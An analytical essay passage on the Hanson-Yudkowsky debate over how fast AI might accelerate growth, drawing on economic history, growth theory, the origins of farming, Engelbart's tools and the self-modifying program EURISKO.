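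Yudkowsky also disliked Hanson's list of past shifts. When Hanson asked what would justify believing in UberTool, Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, then added that farming "sets too low a standard". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky mentioned a blogger who used a different comparison, grouping belief in an intelligence explosion with other beliefs that a new world is coming and claiming that none had ever come true. Hanson grouped the intelligence explosion itself with great economic speed-ups, and so expected another one. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis".

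Hanson replied in a comment on the post that he had offered many arguments besides this projection. He saw a continuum between forecasts based on surface features, such as growth rates, and those based on theories of internal causes, and thought what mattered was how well each had been tested. He has a point, because nobody has measured the causes Yudkowsky had in mind. But the towns show why a tested trend can still fail.

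Hanson was less sure that the series would continue than his forecasts might suggest. In the November 2008 exchange he put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half, and said that other kinds of analysis were therefore worthwhile. He also complained that the opening of his *Spectrum* article was too bold. His last draft had said that the next economy "may" follow a break as dramatic as the earlier ones, but the magazine printed that he expected a more dramatic break. Since he thought the sudden rise of a single AI very unlikely, most of his doubt must have been about other ways the pattern could break.

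### Steps or a smooth curve

Economists studying the same history disagree about whether growth came in steps. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed that growth had accelerated continuously, using population estimates going back a million years. He assumed that a larger population has more ideas and that better technology allows the land to support more people. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. In his data, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

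On this kind of curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,000 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and calculated, partly as a provocation, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Population growth left this path in 1961, as Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) points out.

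Roodman fitted a more flexible version to world output since 10,000 BC that let random shocks such as epidemics speed up or slow down growth. He estimated that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy to the power 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling then takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling took 20 years, the next would take about 14 years and the one after that about 9, and infinitely many doublings would take about 63 years in total. In Roodman's full model the median date for infinite output was 2047, and the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. That chance is only as reliable as the model, and Roodman did not think output would become infinite. He thought growth might speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might collapse because it had damaged something it depends on.

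He found it strange that Hanson's model combines growth modes that all exist from the beginning, since this means the industrial economy must have been present in some tiny form among our ape-like ancestors. If that economy doubled every 6.3 years, its output two million years ago would have been its 2020 output divided by a number with more than 95,000 digits. This can't be taken literally. Hanson does mention an alternative in which a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology.

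Hanson's history and Roodman's are less different than they seem. In Hanson's table, the economy doubled about eight times in each era and the growth rate doubled seven or eight times at each shift, so over the whole period the growth rate rose almost in proportion to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model. Roodman also noted that an unending series of such shifts would make the economy reach infinite size in a finite time. The accounts differ about the near future, because the growth rate should already be rising on Roodman's curve but can stay constant until the next shift on Hanson's.

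The last century fits Hanson better. He pointed out that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology left a visible mark on it. Roodman agreed that output per person in the leading economies had grown at a nearly constant rate for 200 years, but he thought this was the harder fact to explain. Standard growth models produce steady growth only if an economist assumes that something in them grows steadily. Hanson argued that growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, and quickens because a larger economy can try more ideas. He did not explain why these two effects should cancel out for thousands of years.

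In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson suggested how both patterns could be real. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, the number of people looking for them has to grow exponentially to keep growth steady. Growth could accelerate while higher output led to more people, but it stopped accelerating once families no longer had more children as they got richer. If this is right, steady growth since about 1880 is no evidence against the earlier acceleration, and future growth depends on whether higher output can again produce more workers.

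Other economists doubt that growth is exponential even within an era. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labor and capital, rises by similar amounts each year rather than by similar percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but only 1% once it reaches 200. Philippon's earlier paper, *Additive Growth*, found that the size of the yearly gain changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. This supports Hanson's idea of rare shifts but not his steady percentages, and it adds a shift missing from his table.

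### How good are the ancient figures?

Nobody measured world output before modern times, and researchers rely heavily on the same few guesses. One of the main sources is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of world population. The economic historian Angus Maddison drew on it for all his figures before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). DeLong used Kremer's population series, which also draws on the atlas, so agreement between his data and Maddison's may only reflect their shared source.

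DeLong also had to estimate ancient incomes. He noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, population grew faster when people were richer. He wrote in an article for Equitable Growth, a research organization, that each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He used this relation to infer earlier incomes from population growth. The oldest output figures therefore contain no separate information about income, and any error in the population estimates affects them twice.

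Hanson's count of doublings also depends on a correction for new products. DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of modern spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four. Hanson used the series with this correction, which adds two doublings to the industrial era. Without it, his count of about nine doublings would be closer to seven, and the next shift would no longer look overdue. However, a similar correction after 2000 would shorten the 19-year doubling to about 16 years, which is closer to his model but still too slow.

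The hunting era has the weakest data. Hanson's evidence is a population of about 10,000 two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC, and about four million when farming began. These estimates imply that the population doubled every 222,000 years between the first two dates and every 247,000 years afterwards. Those rates look steady, but three rough points can't show whether the population grew smoothly or rose and crashed many times in between. The geneticists who supplied the two earlier estimates claimed only that they could not reject exponential growth.

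In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that the figures from before the Industrial Revolution were too unreliable to show that growth had risen steadily with the size of the economy, as the smooth curves imply, and that a few separate speed-ups were at least as plausible. Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth rises in direct proportion to size. Rejecting that does not rule out a weaker effect, such as Roodman's power of 0.55. Roodman also complained that neither Garfinkel nor the others in the dispute had systematically measured how well each model fits.

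Forecasts from smooth curves are sensitive to the data used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports the results of fitting the curve to different periods. A curve fitted to data from about the year 0 to 500 reaches infinite output between 1700 and 2000. One fitted to data from 500 to 1000 reaches it around 2100, and one fitted to data from 1300 to 1950 reaches it in the late twentieth century. Most of these dates have already passed.

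Garfinkel's criticism weakens Hanson's case too, because Hanson took his growth rates for hunting and farming from the same figures. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson acknowledged that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras were "pretty poor". He proposed checking his model against archaeology instead. The model implied that growth had accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution 50,000 years ago, when many researchers believed modern behavior had suddenly appeared. He cited stone-pointed spears much older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but gradual change in tools would fit Kremer's curve equally well.

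### The forecast beside more recent ones

In *The Great Cycle Rule*, another later post, Hanson again forecast a new growth mode within a century, with a transition of ten years or less and a doubling time of about a month. He does not infer from this that machines will soon take over most work. In the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu disagreed with a kind of extrapolation they associated with Hanson, which starts from the very small share of the economy that AI has automated and implies that full automation would take centuries.

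Recent forecasts mostly predict far slower growth than Hanson's next mode. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect rapid progress in AI but consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is more reasonable, which would double an economy every 14 to 18 years. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* describes a higher estimate, in which the economy doubles about once a year. The estimate uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labor were free. An economy that doubled every month, as Hanson forecast, would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

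## What made farming and industry speed growth up

Hanson's forecast needs only the sizes of the past speed-ups, which he could measure without knowing their causes. In the comments on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he explained that by "farming" he meant whatever made growth rise at that time. Yudkowsky's argument depends more on the causes. If growth jumped while people kept searching in the same way, then growth can jump without a change to the searcher, and the speed-ups that came with farming and industry are poor evidence about an AI that redesigns itself.

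### Yudkowsky's account of farming

Yudkowsky had left farming out of his list of major innovations in June 2008. When Hanson raised it, he sketched an account in five steps, which Hanson and Yudkowsky include among the comments:

1. Evolution gives people language, a general grasp of causes and the ability to plan far ahead.
2. People notice that sowing seeds makes plants grow, realize that this could help them six months later, and tell their friends and children.
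3. In some places, well-fed hunter-gatherers give way to a hundred times as many badly fed farmers.
4. The farmers become good enough to have crops to spare. Tax collectors take the surplus, and governments, cities and specialized professions follow.
5. People in the cities invent writing.

He did not think the second step, the discovery of farming, directly mattered for optimization. He thought farming began to matter at the third step, because many more people were then thinking, though perhaps slightly worse than before because of their poor diet. In his later terms, farming gave the search more resources.

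By November, Yudkowsky put less weight on population size. He doubted that a hundred times as many people would accumulate knowledge a hundred times as fast, especially before writing and telephones, since two villages a month's walk apart might each solve the same problem. He now emphasized other effects of farming. Farmers stay in one place and do the same things every year, so they trade repeatedly, run up debts and need to record them, which leads to writing. Their surpluses also support specialists. He suspected that one person spending a whole life on a subject was a bigger gain than going from one hunter-gatherer to a hundred farmers who each think about it occasionally.

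This is plausible. If a hundred farmers each spend 1% of their working time thinking about plows, they put in as many hours as one full-time plowmaker. But most of them will have the same early ideas, and only the plowmaker is likely to reach the problems that take years to solve.

Hanson thought that writing and farming had appeared at roughly the same time, but that writing could hardly have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. He thought farming came from people gradually learning to manage plants and animals, until they knew enough to live off the plants near one place. Similarly, he thought most tools needed thousands of small improvements. He agreed that specialization was a more promising cause of the speed-up than writing, but said it was "still hard to see".

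### What archaeologists have found

People began farming independently in at least eleven parts of the world, and often in several places within each, according to *Let’s go fishing*. The earliest domesticated cereals are about 11,000 to 12,000 years old. People in Mexico domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago, according to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*. In eastern North America, people began growing a group of local crops, including squash and sunflowers, only about 4,000 years ago.

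Hanson's explanation fits these later cases well, since each region would need time to build up its own knowledge. It does not explain as easily why several regions started farming soon after the last ice age. Modern humans had existed for about 300,000 years, and groups with no contact would be unlikely to reach the same level of skill within a few thousand years of each other by chance. A change in climate would have affected them all at about the same time. The two causes are compatible, since a warmer climate could have made farming possible while local knowledge determined when it began. Archaeologists have not agreed on an explanation.

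The evidence that farming developed slowly favors Hanson more clearly. Hunter-gatherers at Jeftelik in western Syria were harvesting wild cereals about 14,000 years ago (*Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*, 2026). *Human-Plant Coevolution* notes that people may have cultivated wild plants for thousands of years before the plants changed, and that the new traits could take thousands more to become fixed. Archaeologists once thought that people in the Middle East domesticated cereals quickly, by deliberately choosing the most useful plants. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes a series of steps that each gave people slightly more control over their food, though the order of the steps is partly a guess based on the habits of recent foragers. Even so, the second step in Yudkowsky's account is that people notice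 that seeds grow and tell their children. People probably took a very long time to put that knowledge to much use.

Better farming skills may not have been enough to make people switch from foraging. Early farmers often got fewer calories for their effort than foragers did, according to *Spread of the cycles*. When few people live on the land, foraging yields more for the same effort. As their numbers grow, wild food becomes scarcer and each extra hour of foraging brings in less, while an extra hour of farming brings in about as much as the last, as long as there is spare land. Above a certain population density, some farming becomes worthwhile. By this explanation, better farming skills, fewer wild animals or more people could each have started the change, and some groups did go back to foraging.

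Archaeologists have tested the idea that population growth forced people to farm. In European cemeteries, the share of young skeletons rises after farming arrives, which suggests that births increased afterwards rather than before. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* counts this as evidence against population pressure. But farming came to Europe largely with migrants from the Middle East, so European cemeteries provide little evidence about why anyone invented it. Eastern North America may be a better test, because people there developed their own crops. *Ancient DNA reveals the timing and persistence of organellar genetic bottlenecks* notes that the record from that region also challenges the idea that population growth and food shortages led people to domesticate plants.

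### How much farming added to the population

The most systematic study of early farming populations compared 200 cemeteries. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports its estimate that women in the Levant, on the eastern shore of the Mediterranean, went from having about 4.5 children to about 10. If 4.5 births per woman had kept the population steady, about two of those children lived to become parents. With ten births and unchanged death rates, more than four would have, and the population would have more than doubled every generation. In Hanson's data, the farming population took about 900 years to double, or roughly 36 generations. Deaths must therefore have soon risen to almost match births.

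Farmers could fill any amount of land within a few generations, so their numbers over thousands of years depended mainly on how quickly they found new land or better ways to use the land they had. This supports Hanson's emphasis on accumulated skill. In the central Mediterranean, for example, the population rose sharply when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago, peaked some 600 years later, and then fell for a long time, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*. Hanson's smooth growth rate averages over many such booms and declines.

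Genetic evidence for the increase is weaker. In *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, Miller, Manica and Amos (2018) used more than 1,700 complete sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, to estimate past population sizes in four large regions. They found no changes that matched the arrival of farming, and most of the changes they did find were much older. Since archaeologists have abundant evidence of growth, the more likely explanation is that this kind of DNA does not record it well.

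The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the comments on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a reader, Michael Vassar, estimated that bison on the Great Plains could have fed five to ten million hunters. Hanson's data put the whole world's population at only four million when farming began. Vassar thought that farming might at first have multiplied the population by only three to five, and that better crops, irrigation and organization multiplied it by a similar factor later. The total gain would then be 9 to 25 times, well short of Yudkowsky's hundred. Another reader objected that hunters drove herds over cliffs and wasted most of the meat, but Vassar had already allowed for waste of up to 80%. However, he was estimating how many hunters the land could have fed, and there may never have been that many.

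### Writing came thousands of years later

Writing began long after farming, although Hanson accepted that the two had coincided. The oldest known writing comes from the city of Uruk in southern Iraq and dates from about 3300 BC, roughly 6,000 years after people in the region domesticated cereals. It therefore can't have caused farming there or the early growth that followed. In Hanson's own model, the acceleration that came with farming was complete about 5,000 years ago, so writing could have caused very little of it.

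The tablets support Yudkowsky's order of events. Most of the earliest are accounts of goods such as grain, beer and livestock, which is close to his guess about debt records. The scribes also copied a standard list of officials and occupations, so specialized professions already existed when writing began.

But farming did not reliably lead to writing. People invented writing independently only three or four times, in Mesopotamia, China, Central America and perhaps Egypt. The Incas governed an empire of perhaps ten million people with records kept on knotted cords. Yudkowsky's cascade is a possible path that most of the places where farming began did not follow.

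Specialization is harder to judge. It probably helped farming societies grow, but it began gradually, so there is no clear starting date to compare with the population figures. A reader pointed out that fairly small numbers of unspecialized nomads had contributed riding, saddles, stirrups and better bows, which neither large populations nor specialists seem to explain. Hanson replied that nomads who lived by raiding farmers were specialized warriors. The reader answered that many of them lived mainly by herding, though they often fought too.

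### Industry and the uses of science

Hanson understood Yudkowsky to credit scientific thinking for the faster growth that came with industry. He objected that people had thought scientifically in many times and places, and that it had not been particularly useful by itself. He guessed that the key was networks of specialists who worked somewhat like scientists, and that such networks could not form until the farming economy was large and dense enough.

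The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, explained the role of science in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) by distinguishing knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to make things. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen often found techniques that worked but didn't know why they worked. They could improve them only by trial and error, so bursts of invention tended to die out. Food canning is a late example of a technique that worked before anyone knew why. The French confectioner Nicolas Appert published his method in 1810, about half a century before Louis Pasteur's work on microbes began to explain it. Until then, canners had no theory they could use to work out how long to heat each kind of food.

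Mokyr argued that scholars and craftsmen in eighteenth-century Europe increasingly shared what they knew. The scholars' explanations helped craftsmen improve their techniques, and those techniques gave scholars new problems and better instruments. He also emphasized Britain's skilled mechanics, who could build what inventors designed, and a society willing to accept change.

Hanson and Mokyr agree that science was not enough by itself and that connections between people mattered. To explain what made those connections possible, Hanson emphasized the size and density of the economy, while Mokyr emphasized culture and institutions. Size alone is a weak explanation, because the Industrial Revolution began in England, which had about five million people in 1700, when China had well over 100 million. Hanson could answer that what matters is the number of connected specialists, and that English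 inventors belonged to a network covering much of Europe. In that case, a forecaster can't tell from an economy's total size when its growth is about to speed up.

Industry supports Yudkowsky's view better than farming does. If Mokyr is right, people found a better way of searching, which produced knowledge they could use to search better still. The economic historian Robert Allen argued instead that wages in Britain were high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers were profitable there but not elsewhere. On this view, inventors began by responding to an unusual opportunity, and the process could start without a change in the method of searching.

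### What economists knew about discoveries

Yudkowsky claimed in November 2008 that economists ignored where discoveries come from. He thought they mostly studied activities that people repeat, such as turning a potato and an hour of labor into a potato clock. Discoveries are all different, so it is hard to measure how many it takes to produce another. He wrote that economics treated higher productivity as supplied from outside by "black-box engineers and scientists", and he invited readers to correct him.

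The same day, Hanson and a reader named Jon pointed Yudkowsky to endogenous growth theory, in which invention is a product of the economy, like its other products. Hanson particularly recommended a 1998 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman. Yudkowsky replied, "I retract my words. Reading now."

His description does fit an older theory. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, technology improves at a steady rate that the economist assumes. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, it improves because firms pay researchers, expecting to profit from new designs. Romer emphasized that an idea, unlike a tractor, can be used by any number of people at once. A better seed design can raise the output of a million farms but only has to be invented once, so larger economies get more out of each invention.

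In Romer's model, productivity grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that this had not happened. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950, but growth had not sped up. He proposed that research becomes harder as technology improves:

growth rate = δ × R ÷ A<sup>β</sup>

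Here R is the number of researchers, A is the level of productivity, and δ is a constant. β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find and the formula is Romer's. If β is 1, keeping growth at the same rate takes twice as many researchers each time productivity doubles.

In his paper, Weitzman proposed that new ideas come from combining existing ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties to get new ones. Ten ideas can be combined in 45 pairs, a hundred in 4,950 and two hundred in 19,900. The number of possible combinations soon far exceeds what anyone can try, so he concluded that the effort available to develop ideas, rather than their supply, eventually limits progress. Yudkowsky's island jumper, for whom each good discovery lies near others, is a looser version of the same idea.

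These theories still include only the number of researchers, not how they think or what would happen if they became cleverer. A reader complained that economists had no mechanism as exact as the physics of a nuclear reactor, and so could not say much about machines that learn faster than people. Hanson replied that growth models seemed "at least as well thought out and disciplined in contact with reality" as Yudkowsky's theories. He had a strong case, since Jones rejected Romer's prediction by counting scientists, and nobody could test claims about optimization velocity in a similar way.

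### A feedback loop that already exists

Growth theory also complicates Yudkowsky's description of the past as "the picture without recursion". In Kremer's model, discoveries that double the food supply also double the population, and with it the number of people who might make the next discovery.

The time the next doubling takes depends on how much more searching it requires. If it requires twice as much, twice as many people need the same time as before. If it requires less, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it requires more, growth slows. The table shows some cases, starting with a doubling that takes 900 years.

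| Search needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Successive doubling times in years | Matching view of history |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 900, 450, 225 | Kremer's population curve |
| 1.37 times as much | 900, 615, 420 | Roodman's curve for world output |
| Twice as much | 900, 900, 900 | Hanson's steady growth within an era |
| Four times as much | 900, 1,800, 3,600 | None |

Weitzman's model may explain why a growing number of searchers would exactly offset the growing difficulty, as Hanson's steady growth requires. If there are always more promising combinations than people can develop, then progress depends on the resources available to develop them, which grow in proportion to the economy. Growth then settles at a steady rate.

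The loop is weaker in a modern economy. When productivity doubles, wages roughly double too, so a country that spends the same share of its income on research can hire only about as many researchers as before. Higher incomes also no longer lead families to have more children. The number of researchers has kept rising mainly because the population has grown, more young people have gone to university, and more countries have taken up research. In Jones's formula, productivity's steady growth rate equals the growth rate of the number of researchers divided by β. If their number rises by 4% a year and β is 3, productivity grows by about 1.3% a year. Machines that did research would strengthen the loop again, because more output could buy more of them without raising their price.

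So the past did contain feedback, but mostly through the number of searchers and their tools. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he meant a change in each searcher's efficiency, which the table leaves out. But doubling the number of researchers produces much the same growth curve as doubling their speed, so past feedback is some evidence about how feedback through efficiency would behave, and particularly about whether the difficulty of finding new ideas would outweigh it.

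### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this difficulty in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated research effort by dividing spending on research by the wages of highly skilled workers, then compared it with the growth it produced. For the US economy as a whole, effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen to a little over half its earlier rate. Growth per unit of research had therefore fallen by a factor of 41. It halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

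"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) reports that progress in individual fields, including crop yields and medicine, takes more researchers than it used to. The best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Measured per doubling, progress became harder much more slowly in chips than in the economy as a whole. Transistor counts doubled about twenty times in that period, so an 18-fold increase in research effort means that each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the one before. Productivity in the whole economy takes around 40 years to double, and growth per unit of research falls eight- or ninefold in that time. By the reasoning in the table, an economy whose researchers increased only in step with its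 productivity would slow down sharply, whereas progress in chips would have sped up enormously if the number of chip researchers had doubled with every doubling of transistors.

The figure of 41 may overstate the problem. It measures growth in percentages, and if productivity rises by similar amounts each year, as Philippon found, percentage growth per researcher would fall even if each researcher added as much as before. Some research, such as work on safer drugs or cleaner air, also has benefits that productivity statistics mostly leave out.

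The fall may reflect how people organize research as well as how hard the ideas are. Twenty-three times as many researchers will duplicate some of each other's work and spend more time coordinating, and the added ones may be less able on average. Yudkowsky's AI would suffer less from these problems if it could think faster without dividing the work. But if the ideas themselves have become harder, a faster mind would face the same difficulty and reach the hard ideas sooner. Bloom and his colleagues measured the total decline and did not separate these causes.

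## Engelbart's tools and EURISKO, two feedback loops that died out

National statistics mix the effects of more researchers, better tools and harder problems, so economists can learn little from them about any single feedback loop. Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about two much smaller cases, in which one person built tools for improving tools. Hanson brought up Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who wanted computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computers. Yudkowsky answered partly with EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could change its own rules. In both cases, the improvements soon stopped producing enough further improvements to keep the loop going.

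### Engelbart's plan

Hanson described UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its own tools in secret. The next day he named Engelbart as the person who, as far as he knew, had come closest to trying this.

Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, treated a person and their tools, concepts and methods as one system and looked for ways to improve the whole. He had in mind a way of working in which human hunches and powerful electronic aids support each other, rather than "isolated clever tricks" (quoted in Nielsen, 2015). In a passage reproduced on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019), he claimed that people who amplify their intelligence are applying the same principle that natural evolution followed in developing basic human abilities.

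In 1968 Engelbart's team showed its system to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included the first computer mouse the public had seen, text editing on a screen, video conferencing, email, and hypertext, the kind of linked documents later used on the web. But in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. He was still looking for support in 2003, when he gave *Improving Our Ability to Improve* the subtitle "A Call for Investment in a New Future".

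Hanson thought this should have been an ideal case. Engelbart had understood early that computers were unusually good at improving each other, had foreseen many of the details, and had led a skilled team for years. Yet the team's tools did not seem to make it radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because he would still have lacked the thousands of small improvements that a large community supplies. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to do what UberTool could not.

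A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Engelbart's UberTool had "pretty much" arrived in the form of the computing industry. No one could place two billion transistors on a chip without using the previous generation of chips. This is true, but it supports Hanson, because that feedback loop runs through an entire industry and has not put any single team far ahead of the rest of the world.

### Counting what each improvement sets off

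Yudkowsky's answer depends on an idea from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of further splits that one split causes. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago, stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, the team pulled out the last control rod in stages. The radiation rose and then leveled off after each of the early stages, but after the final one, with k at 1.0006, it kept rising and doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped the reactor 28 minutes later.

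A small change in k can therefore have a large effect. If each split causes k others on average, one split leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ + … splits. When k is below 1, this sum is 1 ÷ (1 − k). At 0.9994, one split leads to about 1,700 in all and the chain ends. At 1.0006, the chain keeps growing until something in the reactor changes.

Yudkowsky suggested asking roughly the same question about an AI, namely how many further improvements each improvement sets off. He acknowledged that the comparison is inexact, because Fermi's neutrons did the same thing every time, while a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. k is therefore an average over many different improvements, and it can change as the work goes on.

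His example of a k below 1 is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run and makes them faster. Running such a compiler on its own code would make it work faster, but it would normally still produce the same translations, so running it on itself again would gain nothing.

Yudkowsky then imagined a compiler that has too little time to find every possible speed-up. Suppose its first pass makes it 20% faster. It can now do 20% more optimizing in the same time, so the next pass finds a 24% speed-up instead of 20%. The pass after that finds 24.8%. The gains are 20%, then a fifth of that, then a fifth of that:

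20% + 4% + 0.8% + 0.16% + … = 20% ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 25%

With k at 0.2, the compiler improves itself on every pass but never gets more than 25% faster than it was at the start.

A k below 1 can still have a large effect. By the same formula, a k of 0.9 multiplies the first gain by ten, and a k of 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred. A k above 1 means that growth continues, but it can be slow if k is close to 1 or each round takes a long time. At a k of 1.0006, the number of splits takes about 1,155 rounds to double. In Fermi's reactor, that took two minutes because each round lasted about a tenth of a second. If each round of improvement took a month, the same k would produce a doubling about once a century.

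### Why the mouse was not enough

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's k was far below 1, partly because Engelbart had underestimated how much thinking happens where people can't observe it. Suppose Engelbart believed that struggling with the typewriter took up ten times as much of a writer's effort as it really did. A word processor that he expected to make the writer 20% more productive would then achieve only 2%, because finding good sentences and arguments would be as hard as before. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper.

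The other reason applies to any small group. A company that makes 1% of the technical progress it uses can apply its private advantage only to that 1%. The rest comes from chip makers, power companies and programmers elsewhere, who don't have its tools. A 50% improvement in the company's own work therefore speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Engelbart never tried to run UberTool, and Yudkowsky concluded that he would have failed if he had. He could have kept a small advantage to himself or sold it to everyone.

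Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that only gains reinvested in better tools mattered here. He doubted that computer science would be far behind without the mouse, and pointed out that some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, an old text editor. But the 10% was a guess, and he had no measurement of the reinvested share.

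Yudkowsky also explained the difference with the early version of his five levels, which run from evolution through the brain's own processing, methods of finding things out, and knowledge of the world to particular problems. Changes nearer to evolution have greater effects. A mouse solves a particular problem, so it belongs at the bottom. It helps people record and rearrange ideas, but it doesn't change the brain that has them. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point. He thought computers had so far improved human thinking less than the Scientific Revolution had. Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen similarly wrote in *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* that computers had been much less transformative than language and writing.

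Ranking changes by level suggests that a change to the brain should matter more than a new mouse, but it doesn't show whether the brain change would raise k above 1. EURISKO is a better test of whether a change's level is what matters, since it could change rules much nearer the top.

### A program that could change its own rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, first built a program called AM, for Automated Mathematician. He gave it 115 basic concepts about sets and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what makes an idea worth exploring. One rule was to look at extreme cases. By applying it to numbers with few divisors, AM arrived at the prime numbers.

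Johnson (1984) reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that after about 200 discoveries, the share of AM's new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%. AM started to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that its rules suited sets, where it had started, but not the number theory it had reached. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new rules for each new field.

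The obvious remedy was to let the program search for new heuristics as well as new concepts, but this proved much harder than Lenat expected. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, explained why. AM worked by making small changes to short pieces of code, and in mathematics a small change to the code for a useful concept often gives another useful concept. For example, loosening a test of whether two lists are identical can give a test of whether they are the same length, which leads towards the idea of number. But Lenat had written AM's heuristics as large pieces of code, and small changes to them almost always produced something useless.

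For EURISKO he therefore invented a language that broke each rule into dozens of labeled parts, such as the conditions for using it and the actions to take. Small changes to these parts usually gave a meaningful new rule. Each rule and concept also had a score for how useful it had been. Since EURISKO stored its rules in the same form as everything else, a rule could act on other rules, or on itself.

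In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. About 200 were interesting, and 11 of those were valuable new heuristics. One was that if you are going to use the inverse of a function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. EURISKO had run into this problem with multiplication, which is quick, and its inverse, factoring, which is slow.

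### Two wins at Traveller

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships with a budget of a trillion credits. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and players had to choose about 50 features for each ship. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and left the program running at night. It designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. It simulated about 10,000 battles and used 1,300 hours of computing time.

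Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Lenat had given EURISKO a similar fleet to start from, but it ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships in four exchanges of fire and destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20. It won the tournament, although no one connected with the program had played the game before.

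The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only a week or so before the tournament. EURISKO won again, with a fleet of fast ships that had no armor. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough the first time, but that some of the rules EURISKO had learned were general enough to reuse. One was to choose solutions that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. This reuse is the best evidence that EURISKO got better at searching, because what it had learned in one search made the next one faster. The organizers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won again.

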